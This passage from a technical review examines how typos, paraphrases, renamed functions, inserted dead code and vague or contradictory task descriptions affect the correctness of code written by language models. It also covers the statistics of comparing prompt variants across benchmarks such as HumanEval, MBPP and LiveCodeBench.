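Comparing the original and the variant task by task also makes small effects easier to detect, since both prompts face the same easy and hard problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated how far apart two models that solve about half of HumanEval must score for the difference to be statistically significant:

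| Comparison | One run per task | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall scores only | 11 points | 8 points |
| Task by task | 8 points | 2–4 points |

These figures are for two different models. The same model's results on an original and a lightly edited prompt should usually agree more closely, so the detectable difference may be even smaller. The earlier advice to add tasks before adding runs suits a single overall score, where much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks the benchmark happens to include. In a paired comparison, most of the variation in task difficulty cancels out and the randomness of the runs matters more, so repeated runs can be worthwhile.

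A raw flip rate is less useful than a comparison of pass rates. If the original passes with probability $p$ and the variant with probability $q$, the chance of a flip is

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

With $p=q=0.9$, 18% of tasks flip although the edit has no effect. If $q$ falls to 0.8, the flip rate rises to 26%. In this case, subtracting the flip rate between two runs of the original prompt would isolate the extra eight points. But if $p=0.5$, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of $q$, so an edit could raise the pass rate from 50% to 90%, or lower it to 10%, without changing the flip rate. Testers who can run each prompt several times should therefore estimate a pass rate for each task and wording, and compare those rates.

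### Spending a fixed number of runs

If a tester can make only 20 runs on variants of one task, running 20 variants once each gives a better estimate of the average pass rate than running four variants five times each, although the repeated runs give a better estimate for each variant. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a study of coding agents, whose runs are expensive, but the result applies equally to reworded descriptions.

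A run's result is random for two reasons. Some variants are harder than others, so the pass rate $p_V$ varies between variants, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A run on a given variant may also pass or fail by chance, which adds an average variance of $\nu = \operatorname{E}[p_V(1-p_V)]$.

If the tester runs one randomly chosen variant $K$ times, the share of passes has variance $\sigma^2 + \nu/K$. Repeating the variant reduces the chance variation between runs, but the variant may still be an unusually easy or hard one. Averaging over $N$ independent variants divides the whole expression by $N$. With a total of $R=NK$ runs, the variance of the estimate is

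$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\nu}{NK} = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

For a fixed $R$, the second term doesn't depend on how the tester divides up the runs. The first term grows with $K$ if the variants differ in difficulty, so $K=1$ is best in that case. If they don't differ, every division is equally good. Using a single run per variant doesn't bias the estimate, since the expected result of each run is $\mu$.

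As an example, let the average pass rate be $\mu=0.7$ and the variance between variants $\sigma^2=0.05$. The two kinds of variance always add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.21 here, so $\nu$ is 0.16. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated pass rate, then depends on the division as follows:

| Variants | Runs of each | Variance of the estimate | Standard error |
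|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.0105 | 10.2 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.0130 | 11.4 points |
| 4 | 5 | 0.0205 | 14.3 points |
| 1 | 20 | 0.0580 | 24.1 points |

A tester who insisted on five runs per variant would need about 39 runs to match the precision of 20 single runs.

There is only one original prompt, so the tester has no choice but to repeat it. Mahmud and colleagues ran each original task 20 times and each of 20 variants once. If the original's pass rate is 0.8 and the variants' average is 0.7, the standard error of the difference is

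$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times0.2}{20} + \frac{0.7\times0.3}{20}} = 0.136$$

This gives a 95% margin of about 27 points either way for one task, far more than the true difference of 10 points. Mahmud and colleagues similarly report that they could detect a change in an individual task only if it was about 25 points or larger. Averaging over 28 tasks with the same pass rates would reduce the margin to about five points.

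For the same reason, adding tasks is better than adding runs of each task for estimating the average effect of an edit on tasks in general. Mahmud and colleagues instead treat their tasks as fixed, so their confidence intervals account for randomness in the runs and variants but not in the choice of tasks.

One run per variant can't show which variants are hard, or how much of the variation comes from wording and how much from chance. Two runs of each variant are enough to separate the effects of wording and chance on average, because the probability that both runs pass is $\operatorname{E}[p_V^2] = \mu^2+\sigma^2$. In the example, both runs would pass for 54% of variants, compared with 49% if all variants were equally hard, and the difference of 0.05 is $\sigma^2$. A tester who wants to rewrite the worst prompts, and not just estimate the average, needs to rerun the suspicious ones.

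### Distance to the first failure

All the scores so far treat a variant with one changed word the same as one with five. Paul and colleagues instead use scenario domain analysis, the outward search described earlier, to measure how much a prompt can differ from the original before the program changes.

For each task $t$, the method records the distance $d(t,f_t)$ to the first failing paraphrase and the distance $d(t,l_t)$ to the last successful one before it. If the nearest four paraphrases are at distances 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50 and only the fourth fails, these distances are 0.50 and 0.35. Both are necessary because language comes in discrete steps, and there may be no paraphrase between the two that would locate the boundary more precisely. The final scores are the averages over the test set $T$:

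$$R^o = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} d(t,f_t), \qquad R^* = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} d(t,l_t)$$

Paul and colleagues tested four old models (Gemini Pro 1.0, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B) on 900 Java tasks, 600 from textbooks and 300 from real questions. The first failure occurred at an average straight-line distance, between vectors that represent the texts, of 0.53 for Gemini Pro, 0.51 for Codex, and 0.40 to 0.41 for Llama 2 and Falcon 7B.

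Paul and colleagues conclude that replacing two or three words with near-synonyms is enough, on average, to make a correct answer incorrect. The textbook descriptions average about 17 words, so two or three words are a sizeable part of the prompt, and many of the replacements don't fit the context. The finding therefore applies more to clumsy wording of very short prompts than to careful paraphrases of detailed ones.

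The number of replaced words also does not distinguish the models very well. Averaged over the ten distance measures, it was 2.25 for Gemini Pro and 2.04 for Falcon, even though Falcon is much worse at programming. A weak model can score well because the method detects changes in behaviour, not errors.

Paul and colleagues' search averaged under 17 queries per task for every model and distance measure, whereas another search method they cite needs 148 to 286 queries to find one failure. Their method is still slow because each query takes nearly six minutes, over five of which are spent generating tests for the new program. A task with 15 queries takes about an hour and a half.

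The measured distance may be too large, because the search can miss the nearest failure if its list omits any allowed paraphrases that are close to the original. If each word in a 12-word description has five possible replacements, there are 60 paraphrases with one replaced word and 1,650 with two. The average list had only 236 paraphrases, so it probably omitted many close ones.

The method runs each paraphrase only once, so chance failures can make the distance too small. If a model's program behaved differently on 7% of runs for reasons unrelated to the wording, the search would stop after an average of $1/0.07$, or about 14, paraphrases. This is close to the number of queries in Paul and colleagues' searches, but the number of queries alone isn't enough to determine whether chance or something else caused their failures.

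The same uncertainty affects their finding that robustness declines as tasks become more complex. They measured complexity by the number of independent paths through the reference solution, and its correlation with the straight-line distance was about −0.98 or stronger for all four models. But complex tasks probably also produce more chance differences between runs, which would end the search sooner. A suitable control would send the original description repeatedly, count the queries until the program's behaviour changes, and compare that count with the count for paraphrases.

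## What rewording, typos and renaming do to correctness

CodeGen-16B-mono lost 58% of its HumanEval score when Wang and colleagues changed the task descriptions for ReCode. In the NLPerturbator experiments by Chen and colleagues, six models of similar age lost about 3% on average. Both sets of changes include typos, stray capitals and paraphrases. The results differ so much mainly because ReCode reports the worst case over dozens of variants, often with many mistakes in each prompt, while NLPerturbator reports an average.

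### Worst-case results

The table shows how many tasks CodeGen-16B-mono solved with the original prompt and how many it solved with every variant of it. The original scores are higher in the last two rows because those prompts include half of the reference solution.

| Part changed | HumanEval, original | HumanEval, every variant | MBPP, original | MBPP, every variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5% | 12.8% | 40.7% | 16.3% |
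| Function name | 30.5% | 21.3% | 40.7% | 27.9% |
| Syntax of partial code | 54.9% | 15.9% | 57.1% | 3.8% |
| Layout of partial code | 54.9% | 35.4% | 57.1% | 40.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most sensitive to changes in syntax. But this result comes almost entirely from one of the six syntax changes, the insertion of dead code. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono solved 15.9% of the tasks on every dead-code variant, the same as its score for all six changes combined. The two scores also match for five of the other eight models. Swapping operands, renaming variables or turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop lowered CodeGen-16B-mono's score by only 2% to 14%. Inserting dead code can also put a `break` where Python doesn't allow one, so some of the dead-code failures are caused by invalid code in the prompt rather than by the model.

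In other cases the altered prompt is valid and the model does go wrong. One task asks for a number written in another base, and the partial code stops just inside the main loop. With dead code added, it ends like this:

```python
    ret = ""
    while x > 0:
        for _i_3 in range(0):
            return ret
```

The inner loop never runs, so the model still has to write the lines that compute the digits. CodeGen-16B-mono added only an empty line, and the resulting function runs forever for any positive number. Wang and colleagues suspect that the inserted `return` caused this error, which is plausible because the finished function should end with `return ret`.

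For descriptions, the loss depends a lot on the kind of change. These are CodeGen-16B-mono's worst-case drops for each kind separately, as a share of its original score:

| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Random capitals | 42% | 35% |
| Added or missing spaces | 42% | 29% |
| Keyboard typos | 38% | 31% |
| Replaced synonyms | 34% | 43% |
| Swapped letters | 32% | 25% |
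| Inserted synonyms | 26% | 29% |
| Translation and back | 20% | 5% |
| Changed inflections | 12% | 2% |
| Past tense | 0% | 1% |
| Future tense | −2% | 2% |

A negative drop means that the model solved more tasks after the change. The order of the rows partly reflects how many versions of each change were tested. Wang and colleagues made five versions of each random change but only one of each non-random change, such as translation into a fixed language and back, so typos had five chances to cause a failure and back-translation had one. Layout changes show the same pattern. On HumanEval, this model had no drop when an empty line was added after the docstring, always in the same place, but a 17% drop when empty lines were added at random places in five versions.

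The worst-case drop limits how small or large the average drop can be. The 38% for typos means that roughly 38% of the tasks the model had solved failed on at least one of five variants. The average loss per variant could therefore be anywhere from just under 8%, if each of those tasks failed on only one variant, to 38%, if each failed on all five. For the combined figure of 58%, with up to 50 variants per task, the lower limit is only about 1%. ReCode thus shows that most of the tasks this model solved failed on at least one variant, but it gives little information about how often a single prompt with typos would have failed.

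Renaming MBPP's functions in camel case changed which tasks failed more than how many failed, as back-translation did for CodeGen-6B-mono. CodeGen-16B-mono's score went from 40.7% to 40.8%, although 69 of the 974 tasks switched between passing and failing.

### Average results

For NLPerturbator, Chen and colleagues tested InCoder, Code Llama, CodeGeeX2, CodeGen2.5, StarCoder and WizardCoder, all with 6 to 16 billion parameters. Each model wrote 15 programs per prompt at temperature 0.2, and the score is the average share of programs that passed. Chance failures therefore affect the original prompt and its variant equally.

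Over all 21 kinds of change, including the three combinations, average pass@1 fell from 31.8% to 30.9% on HumanEval and from 47.1% to 46.2% on MBPP. These are relative drops of 2.8% and 1.9%. The paper's abstract gives a larger average, 4.8% to 6.1%, but that range belongs to a single kind of change, turning a command into a question. Here are the scores for some of the changes:

| Change to the description | HumanEval | MBPP |
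|---|---|---|
| None | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Space inside a word | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Rephrased sentence | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Keyboard typo | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Command to question | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Synonym | 31.2% | 46.3% |
| Extra capital letter | 31.5% | 47.1% |

The synonym row is recalculated from the six models' individual scores. The paper's printed averages for synonyms, 18.3% and 27.7%, must be wrong, because five of the six models scored higher than that on each benchmark. The printed averages imply that the models lose about 40% of their accuracy when a synonym is substituted, but the true figure is about 2%.

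On MBPP, rewording prompts as questions did the most damage. InCoder's drop there, from 19.7% to 15.6%, was the largest in the study. On HumanEval, split words, rephrasing and typos all hurt slightly more than questions did. WizardCoder, which was trained on instructions, hardly reacted to questions, going from 43.9% to 44.0% on HumanEval and from 57.1% to 56.1% on MBPP. Models that mainly learned to continue source code have seen few docstrings that begin with "Can you", which may be why the others lost more. If so, Chen and colleagues' advice to prefer statements over questions probably matters less for today's assistants, which get requests in every form.

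Stray capitals lowered correctness by 42% for CodeGen-16B-mono in ReCode, but by about 1% for the models in NLPerturbator. The two studies applied this change very differently, with 15 extra capitals in ReCode's sample sentence ("WriTe a fUnctiOn to find All woRds") and one in NLPerturbator's. Capitals in the middle of words also break up familiar tokens, so 15 of them greatly change the model's input even though a person can still read the sentence easily.

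The number of mistakes in a prompt seems to matter more than the number of kinds. Chen and colleagues combined typos with deleted letters, applying each at half its usual rate, and the models scored 30.2% on HumanEval, almost the same as with typos alone. Romanou and colleagues applied a second change at full strength on top of the first. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, some pairs lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. They also found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos to a prompt.

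The studies disagree about which benchmark is more affected. In ReCode, changed descriptions caused an average worst-case drop of 61% on HumanEval and 75% on MBPP. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to MBPP's more varied coding style. NLPerturbator found slightly larger losses on HumanEval, and Chen and colleagues suggest that its longer descriptions are the reason. Neither study tested its explanation, and HumanEval's prompts also received more edits in NLPerturbator, which sets the number of edits in proportion to the length of the text.

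### Java, C++ and JavaScript

Both of those studies used only Python. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, applied ReCode's changes to versions of HumanEval in Java, C++ and JavaScript. They also translated EvalPlus's extra tests, which raised the average number of tests per task from about 7 to more than 700. They tested six models, of which Magicoder (6.7B) and Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) were by far the strongest. The table shows those two models' scores after changes to the description, with two rules for what counts as a success:

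| Model and language | Original | Right on 5 of 5 variants | Right on at least 3 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder, Java | 63% | 42% | 56% |
| Magicoder, C++ | 55% | 37% | 49% |
| Magicoder, JavaScript | 51% | 30% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, Java | 55% | 27% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, C++ | 57% | 38% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, JavaScript | 60% | 35% | 53% |

Magicoder's drop in JavaScript is 41% by the strict rule and 6% by the lenient one, for the same programs.

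These worst-case scores are also less strict than ReCode's, because they average over the ten kinds of description change, while ReCode requires success on all ten at once. Averaging ReCode's results the same way would reduce CodeGen-16B-mono's drop on HumanEval from 58% to 24%. By that measure, the newer and much better models in the table look less robust than a model from 2022.

Chance probably accounts for part of this. Wang and colleagues used greedy decoding. Rabbi and colleagues also call their approach greedy, but they list a temperature of 0.2 and report that identical prompts produced varied outputs. One of their changes turns a Java name such as `getPositive` into `get_positive`, which can be done only one way, so all five variants of a prompt are identical. Qwen2.5-Coder solved only 32% of the tasks on all five, compared with 55% on a single run of the original. Some of that gap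 must come from requiring five successes instead of one.

The lenient rule is also biased. A model that solves a task on 90% of runs will solve it on at least three of five runs 99% of the time, so the rule can raise the model's score even when the new wording doesn't help. Rabbi and colleagues saw slight improvements under this rule and took them as a hint that rewording prompts could help, but the improvements are small enough that the rule alone could have produced them.

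They also rank Java as the most resilient language and C++ as the most sensitive. Their worst-case results support this ranking only for changes to partial code. After syntax changes, the average drop over the six models was 57% in C++, about 40% in JavaScript and 38% in Java. After description changes, the order reversed, with drops of 62% in Java, 55% in JavaScript and 49% in C++. These averages also give too much weight to weak models. InCoder-1B solved only 2% of the original Java tasks, or three or four problems, so its 88% drop means very little.

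Dead code was again an outlier. Magicoder's Java score fell from 86% to 4%, although it stayed at 64% or higher after every other syntax change. Java's own rules may explain some of this. In a JavaScript example, the inserted block is

```javascript
while (false) {
    j < numbers.length;
}
```

JavaScript accepts this block and skips it. A Java compiler would reject it because the loop body is unreachable and a bare comparison isn't a valid statement, so no completion of the Java prompt could compile. But Magicoder also fell from 74% to 9% in JavaScript, where the block is legal, so Java's rules can't be the main reason for the drop.

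The stronger tests made little difference to the measured robustness. Magicoder's worst-case drop for Java descriptions was 30% with the original tests and 33% with the extended ones. The extra tests caught more wrong programs for both the original and the altered prompts, so the relative loss hardly changed.

### How a small change produces a wrong program

Published examples give some idea of what goes wrong, although researchers naturally choose striking ones. In each of these cases, the model solved the task with the original prompt:

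| Model | Change | Core of the original program | Core of the new program |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | "does it consist of" becomes "does it it consist of" | `len(set(string.lower()))` | `len(set(string))` |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | Typos such as "the decimal pert of the number" | `number - int(number)` | `int(number) + (number - int(number))` |
| CodeGen-16B-mono | `remove_lowercase` becomes `removeLowercase` | Keeps only the capital letters | `str1.lower()` |
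| CodeGen-6B-multi | `greatestCommonDivisor` becomes `grewtestCommonDivisor` | Euclid's algorithm | Subtracts one number from the other and returns the wrong one |

The first task is to count the distinct characters in a string regardless of case, but the new program counts the uppercase and lowercase forms of a letter separately. The second is to return the part of a number after the decimal point, but the new program adds the whole part back on and so returns the original number. The third is to delete lowercase letters, but the new program makes every letter lowercase. All four programs still do something related to the request, and each contains one mistake.

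All four programs also contradict an example in their own prompt. In StarCoder's prompt, `'xyzXYZ'` has 3 distinct characters, but its new program counts 6. The decimal prompt gives 0.5 for an input of 3.5, but the new program returns 3.5. These models wrote each program in one pass, without checking it against the examples. A user would have caught all four errors by running the examples.

Other programs fail because the model copies the damage from the prompt into the code. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to individual words made HumanEval scores collapse almost completely, because models reproduced the changes in their programs. After random word splits, one program contained this line:

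```python
return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)
```

Without the extra spaces, this is the correct answer to the decimal task in the table, but Python can't parse it as written. The model may have taken `numbe r` straight from the prompt. But the function `int` doesn't appear in the original prompt for that task (only the word "integer" does), so the model seems to have extended the pattern of broken words to it. This makes some sense for a system that learned to continue a text in the style it began in.

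The collapse also reflects how heavily Romanou and colleagues altered the prompts. By default, their software gives each word a 30% chance of being split and a 50% chance of typos. When Chen and colleagues put spaces inside words in the description but not in the code, the average HumanEval score fell by just 6%. The location of the splits matters too, because a split in the function's signature that turns the parameter `number` into `numbe r` makes the prompt invalid Python, and even a perfect completion will fail. Someone repeating this test should split words only in the description and count programs that don't parse separately from those that give wrong answers.

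This problem is largely specific to code, because a single stray space can make a program useless. Romanou and colleagues saw no such corruption in answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen-32B still lost a lot of accuracy on GSM8K, especially when they padded the prompt with extra characters, while Llama 3.3 (70B) stayed fairly stable and improved after some changes.

Function names may matter because models associate them with code in their training data. The greatest common divisor is a standard exercise, and public code contains many copies of Euclid's algorithm under that name. CodeGen-6B-multi wrote something else when one letter of the name was wrong, even though the prompt still described the task in words. Sayeedi and colleagues found that models did much worse on classic problems without the familiar phrasing, which is consistent with this explanation.

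ReCode offers a rough test of this idea. Replacing a word in the name with a synonym removes the exact cue but keeps the name readable. Typos and stray capitals leave the name recognisable to a person but break up its tokens. If memorised names were the main factor, synonyms should do at least as much harm as typos and stray capitals. On HumanEval, CodeGen-16B-mono scored 30.5% with or without synonyms, but typos lowered its score to 27.4% and stray capitals to 25.6%. On MBPP, synonyms lowered the score from 40.7% to 38.4%, and typos raised it to 41.2%. The evidence is mixed and comes from one old model.

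Rabbi and colleagues looked for causes more systematically. For every task that a model had solved with the original prompt, they computed 18 features, such as the share of changed tokens in the description and the length of the generated program. They scored each feature by taking the difference between its average among the failures and its average over all runs, in standard deviations, and multiplying it by the failure rate. Features that measure how much the generated program had changed had some of the highest scores, around 0.10 to 0.15 for Java. These changes are more a symptom of the failure than an explanation, because a program that has stopped working will usually differ from one that works. The amount of change in the description also mattered, which fits the other evidence on the number of mistakes.

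### Model size and newer models

In ReCode, the share of tasks solved on every variant of the prompt was usually higher for larger models in the same family. Averaged over all the changes, it rose from 17.4% for the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen-mono to 21.7% for the 16-billion-parameter version. Much of that increase is because the larger model solves more tasks even when the prompt is unchanged.

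Rabbi and colleagues report that larger models aren't reliably more robust. For example, between the 2-billion and 6-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen-multi, the worst-case drop after description changes rose from 56% to 66% in Java but fell from 57% to 50% in C++. The two versions solved only 14% and 15% of the original Java tasks, about 23 and 25 problems, so one or two problems could account for such a shift. The finding is a good reason not to assume that bigger models are more robust, but these models are too small to show what happens at the scale of current ones.

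Romanou and colleagues give detailed results for the newest models in these studies, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos, 6.5 to long runs of spaces and at most 0.4 to paraphrases. GPT-5 lost 9.3 points to typos and up to 5.7 to paraphrases, but it ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse than it is in normal use. Letting Claude write out its reasoning only slightly reduced its average loss from three of the most damaging word-level changes, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. These results may not hold when the models write programs, because a multiple-choice answer is a single letter and can't pick up a stray space from the prompt.

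None of these four studies measured how often a model released in 2026 writes correct code after a typo, a paraphrase or a change of name. The older results probably overstate the problem for such models in ordinary use. Many current models reason before they write, and agents can run the examples in the prompt, which would expose errors like the four in the table. HumanEval and MBPP are poorly suited to measuring the remaining effect, because a model that easily solves most of their tasks will rarely be close enough to failure for a typo to matter. A useful new test would need tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

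## What vague, incomplete and contradictory descriptions do

Unlike a typo, a vague, incomplete or contradictory description may leave unclear which program its writer wants. *When Prompts Go Wrong* (Larbi, Bouyousfi et al., 2025) gives an example based on an MBPP task to find the volume of a triangular prism.

From the original description, the model wrote a correct function, which works out the area of the triangle and multiplies it by the prism's length. If the triangle has a base of 6 and a height of 4 and the prism is 10 long, the volume is 12 × 10 = 120. Three defective descriptions led to other functions:

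| Defect | Change to the description | What the new function did |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Omits "triangular" | Expected the area of the base as an input |
| Ambiguous | Speaks of a "three-sided form stretched across a distance" | Returned only the triangle's area (12 in the example) |
| Contradictory | Asks for a computed result and a written formula | Returned both |

All three functions fail the task's tests, but only the second is clearly a mistake, because it doesn't use the distance that is still given in the description. The first is a sensible answer to the incomplete description, since base area times length is the right formula for any prism, and the third follows its description.

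### How far the scores fell

Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite the descriptions in HumanEval and MBPP in these three ways. Five researchers reviewed every variant. They rated 85% as natural and found the intended defect in 93%, and the team edited the rest by hand until the reviewers accepted them. Seven models then wrote one program per prompt: GPT-4, and a smaller and a larger version each of CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5. The original tests stayed in place. These are the seven models' average pass@1 scores:

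| Benchmark | Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.7% | 45.5% | 40.4% | 6.6% |
| MBPP | 42.1% | 24.3% | 25.6% | 17.0% |

The paper summarises the losses as 20 to 40 percentage points. That range is too low for contradictory HumanEval prompts, which lowered individual models' scores by 33.5 to 77.5 points, and slightly too high for some of the MBPP results.

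The contradictory prompts are the hardest to interpret. One HumanEval task is to write a function that swaps uppercase and lowercase letters. In the "contradictory" version, the function should capitalize lowercase letters and leave existing capitals unchanged, which is a consistent description of a different function. A program that follows it turns `Hello` into `HELLO` and fails the tests, which require `hELLO`. Another variant calls for the length of a string "in string format", but the tests require a number. A model can pass such tests only by disregarding part of its instructions, so a high score on them wouldn't be a good sign.

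Many of the other variants lost more than one detail. The ambiguous version of the string-length task, for example, drops the original's signature and two examples, and describes the goal as determining "how much content is in the given piece of text", which could mean characters, words or bytes.

Smaller edits lower scores much less. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) put a single ambiguity into each description and kept the function signature. GPT-4's HumanEval score fell by an average of 7.8 points from a baseline of 72.7%. In the experiments by Larbi and colleagues, ambiguous descriptions lowered GPT-4's score by 39 points from a similar baseline of 73.8%. The size of the drop therefore depends at least as much on how heavily someone rewrites the prompt as on the model.

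Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 7.2 points across their six models. GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that rely on software libraries, inflate this average, which is 4.4 points without them. GPT-4 lost about 29 points there, and nearly the same amount for all four kinds of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. A fault in the test setup therefore seems more likely than an unusual sensitivity to ambiguity.

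### What kinds of errors appeared

Larbi and colleagues associate incomplete descriptions with syntax and type errors, ambiguous ones with programs that run but are based on a misreading of the task, and contradictory ones with inconsistent logic, which they see in Python's name and value errors.

Their counts support these links only weakly. Of 3,114 errors from the largest models, 2,573 were type errors. These can occur when the tests pass three numbers to a function that accepts two. Incomplete descriptions caused 37% of the type errors, but the original descriptions also caused 22%. Name and value errors were more common with the original descriptions than with the contradictory ones.

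There is better evidence that most of the failing HumanEval programs ran normally. GPT-4's programs ran but gave a wrong result 24% of the time with the original descriptions, 54% with incomplete ones, 65% with ambiguous ones and 89% with contradictory ones.

### Whether models notice the defect

A programmer who gets an unclear description can ask what it means. Larbi and colleagues tested whether models can at least recognise one by showing them 300 original and 300 defective descriptions and asking which were clear. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every answer is right, 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong.

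The coefficients ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. The paper's headline range goes up to 0.55, but GPT-4 got that result for naming the type of defect. If a model is equally accurate on clear and unclear descriptions, a coefficient of 0.47 means it classifies about 73% of them correctly. This is better than guessing, but a tool that relied on such a model would miss many defects and raise many false alarms.

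False alarms were the main problem in the later tests by Yang and colleagues. Claude 3.5 flagged 97% of the HumanEval descriptions that contained a word with two meanings, but only 51% of the descriptions it flagged were ambiguous. This implies that it also flagged about 94% of the original descriptions.

Some of those alarms may have been justified. Akli and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities worth fixing in 43.58% of benchmark descriptions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes an unaltered MBPP task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests require the largest integer.

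Richter and Papadakis show that running a prompt several times and checking whether the programs disagree misses many unclear descriptions. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 MBPP descriptions with a missing requirement, and for 66% of the tasks, ten programs in a row behaved identically on the test inputs. Such agreement shows that the model interprets the description consistently, but its interpretation may not be the one the user had in mind. Retrying didn't help much either. With 25 attempts, the model solved 48% of the tasks at least once, compared with 85% from the original descriptions.

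### Short prompts and detailed ones

Akli and colleagues tested whether missing information matters as much in detailed prompts as in short ones by comparing HumanEval with 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. They used ten models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and ran each model once per prompt with greedy decoding.

GPT-5-mini created three variants of each prompt. One HumanEval task, for example, is to insert a number between every two consecutive elements of a list:

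- The deletion variant asks only for the number to be inserted "into the input list". The example, which turns `[1, 2, 3]` and `4` into `[1, 4, 2, 4, 3]`, remains.
- The vaguer variant renames the function from `intersperse` to `place_between` and speaks of "neighboring entries of the provided sequence".
- The formatting variant adds misspellings and drops the colon after the signature.

A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, checked the variants, and three researchers reviewed a sample of 100. Deletions were the least reliable kind. By the model's judgement, 89% of them on HumanEval and 85% on LiveCodeBench removed one requirement and changed nothing else.

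The table gives the average change in pass@1, in percentage points:

| Change | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting noise | −1.1 | −0.4 |

(The −1.1 comes from the ten models' individual scores. The paper's text gives −1.5.)

The best models also lost accuracy. Deleting part of the description lowered GPT-5-mini's score on HumanEval from 96.3% to 86.6% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 95.7% to 86.0%. Vaguer wording combined with a renamed function lowered each score by about 7 points. When Akli and colleagues made the text vaguer but kept the original function name, GPT-5-mini still lost 5.4 points, but Claude lost nothing, so its entire loss came from the renaming.

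Most of the new HumanEval failures were programs that ran but gave wrong results. Deleting a requirement lowered the average share of programs that executed from 95.6% to 95.4%, while pass@1 fell by 11.8 points. GPT-5-mini was an exception when the wording was vaguer, as its execution rate fell by 6.1 points and its pass@1 by 7.3. A mismatch between the new function names and the unchanged tests could cause failures like these, although the paper doesn't mention one. The execution rates for LiveCodeBench don't show whether the failing programs ran. They are almost identical to the pass rates (52.6% and 52.5% for GPT-5-mini, for example), so they evidently don't count wrong programs that ran.

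### Does redundancy protect detailed prompts?

Akli and colleagues attribute the difference between the benchmarks to redundancy. The parts of a LiveCodeBench prompt repeat much of the same information, so a model can often recover a deleted detail from another part. They also measured attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier part of the text when it computes the next token. On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of attention went to the description. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input and output format and the examples, which the edits mostly left unchanged. Attention weights are only indirect evidence, because they don't show which information determined the program.

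*More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) tested the effect of adding detail to prompts. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28% of HumanEval with only the signatures and any supporting code, 80% with a 50-word description and 86% with 100 words. The second 50 words helped much less than the first, as one would expect if later details often repeat or follow from earlier ones.

The net changes in score exaggerate the difference between the two benchmarks, though. The ten models solved an average of 73% of the original HumanEval tasks but only 24% of the LiveCodeBench ones, so on LiveCodeBench they had few successes to lose and many failures that a lucky change could fix. It is more informative to ask what share of the solved tasks each edit broke and what share of the failed ones it fixed. The following percentages combine all ten models:

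| Change | HumanEval, solved tasks broken | LiveCodeBench, solved tasks broken | HumanEval, failed tasks fixed | LiveCodeBench, failed tasks fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement deleted | 20% | 15% | 11% | 4% |
| Vaguer wording | 16% | 17% | 18% | 5% |
| Formatting noise | Not reported | 13% | Not reported | 4% |

Vaguer wording broke about the same share of solved tasks on both benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, 411 gains nearly offset the 430 losses, mainly because failed tasks outnumbered solved ones three to one with the original prompts. The near-zero net effect is therefore not evidence that detailed prompts make a working program less likely to break when the wording becomes vaguer.

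The case for redundancy is stronger for deletions. On LiveCodeBench, a missing requirement broke 15% of the solved tasks, hardly more than the 13% that formatting noise broke without removing anything, so the missing information seems to have mattered little. But the deleted text could also have been unimportant. Contest problems list many limits on input size, and a program can often be correct without them. HumanEval has no separate list of constraints, so a deletion there is more likely to affect the core of the task.

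For *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students removed important information from 419 LiveCodeBench problems. They kept only deletions that they judged a reader couldn't reliably fill in from the remaining text. Pass@1 fell by 7.8 to 19.8 points, even though the models could ask questions before writing the program. GPT-5 dropped from 52.5% to 41.1%. A long prompt helps only if the rest of the text contains the missing detail or enough evidence to infer it.

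The average loss of 0.9 points also hides differences between models. GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points on LiveCodeBench after deletions, with 105 tasks broken and 65 fixed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.003, so this is unlikely to be a chance imbalance. (The table of flips labels this row GPT-4o-mini, but the numbers match GPT-5-mini's scores and GPT-4o-mini appears nowhere else in the results, so the label is probably a slip.)

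### When deleting a requirement helps

In one LiveCodeBench problem, roads of given lengths connect a set of cities without forming loops, and the task is to find the shortest trip that visits every city. A trip that covers every road and returns to its start uses each road twice. Since the traveller doesn't have to return, the best trip saves the longest direct route between any two cities:

$$\text{shortest trip} = 2 \times \text{total road length} - \text{longest route}$$

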